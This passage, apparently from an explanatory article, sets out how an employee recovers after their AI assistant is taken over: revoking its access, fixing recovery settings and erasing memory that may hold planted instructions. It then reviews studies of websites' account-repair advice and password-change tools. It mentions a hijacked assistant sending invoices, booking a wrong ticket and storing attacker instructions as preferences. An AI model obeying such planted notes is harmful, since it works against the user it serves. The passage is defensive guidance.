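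The employee can swap steps 3 and 4. An attacker's recovery address still works while the agent is off, but a planted note does nothing. If the log shows that the assistant touched recovery settings, the employee should fix those first. If the assistant could read mail, the attacker may also have used reset links during the takeover, so the employee needs to check every account that uses the mailbox for recovery.

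Clearing the memory is the step with the least guidance. If the software recorded where each note came from, the employee can delete those that came from outside. If it didn't, a planted instruction looks the same as a real preference, and the safe choice is to erase everything and tell the new assistant their preferences about trains and flights again. Restoring a copy from before the takeover would avoid this, but only if someone knows when the takeover began.

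Some effects cannot be undone. The employee can ask the recipient to delete the invoices and try to cancel the wrong ticket, but no service can take back an email that a stranger has read.

### What websites tell people to do

Most people who repair an account follow whatever advice the website gives. *A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites* (Markert, Adhikari and Das, 2023) examined 158 sites popular in 30 countries for such advice. It used five phases from Neil and colleagues' earlier study of 57 US sites: discovering the break-in, recovering the account, limiting the intruder's access, restoring the service and preventing another attack. An employee whose agent was taken over can usually skip the second phase because they can still sign in. Limiting access corresponds to revoking the agent's authority, and restoring the service corresponds to undoing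 changes.

The table shows the lowest and highest share of sites that gave each piece of advice among ten groups of countries. Each group contained three countries on one continent that rank high or low in cybersecurity.

| Advice | Share of sites |
|---|---|
| Reset the password | 88–92% |
| Check the account's settings | 57–71% |
| Remove third-party access | 47–60% |
| Review or remove activity and content | 22–34% |
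| Sign out everywhere | 19–29% |

Nearly every site recommends the step that is least effective against an agent with its own token. About half mention removing third-party access, which would disconnect the assistant. None of the 31 kinds of advice concerns software that stores instructions, which is unsurprising for a study from 2023. Markert and colleagues confirm the US study's main finding that advice is often incomplete. They also find that the gaps tend to be wider on sites popular in the Global South, though few of those differences were statistically significant.

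Krause and colleagues tested the sites themselves. Few sites announce that a password change ends all sessions, and only about a quarter advise people to sign out everywhere. The two studies used different samples, so we can't say how many sites do neither, but a person who follows the advice exactly will often leave an intruder signed in.

Changing passwords is also still manual work, so an employee who gave an assistant 40 passwords has to change all 40. Krause and colleagues needed between two and six steps to reach the password-change form, and 80 of the 96 sites asked for the current password. Browser makers have backed a standard web address that takes a person or a password manager to the right page, but only 6 of the 111 sites supported it, and only one of those led straight to the form. Only 9 sites labeled all the fields in their sign-in and password forms so that software could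 fill them in reliably. The password manager Dashlane introduced a one-click changer in 2014, rebuilt it in 2021 to handle second factors and risk checks, and dropped it in 2022 because it broke whenever sites changed their forms.

An agent that operates a browser can find a badly labeled form much as a person does, so it could probably do better than Dashlane's tool. But it would need all 40 current passwords, and often access to the mailbox where some sites send codes. An employee who has just shut down one assistant for misusing that kind of access may not want to give it to another. If the first assistant had used delegated tokens, the employee could have revoked them on each service's settings page and kept all 40 passwords.
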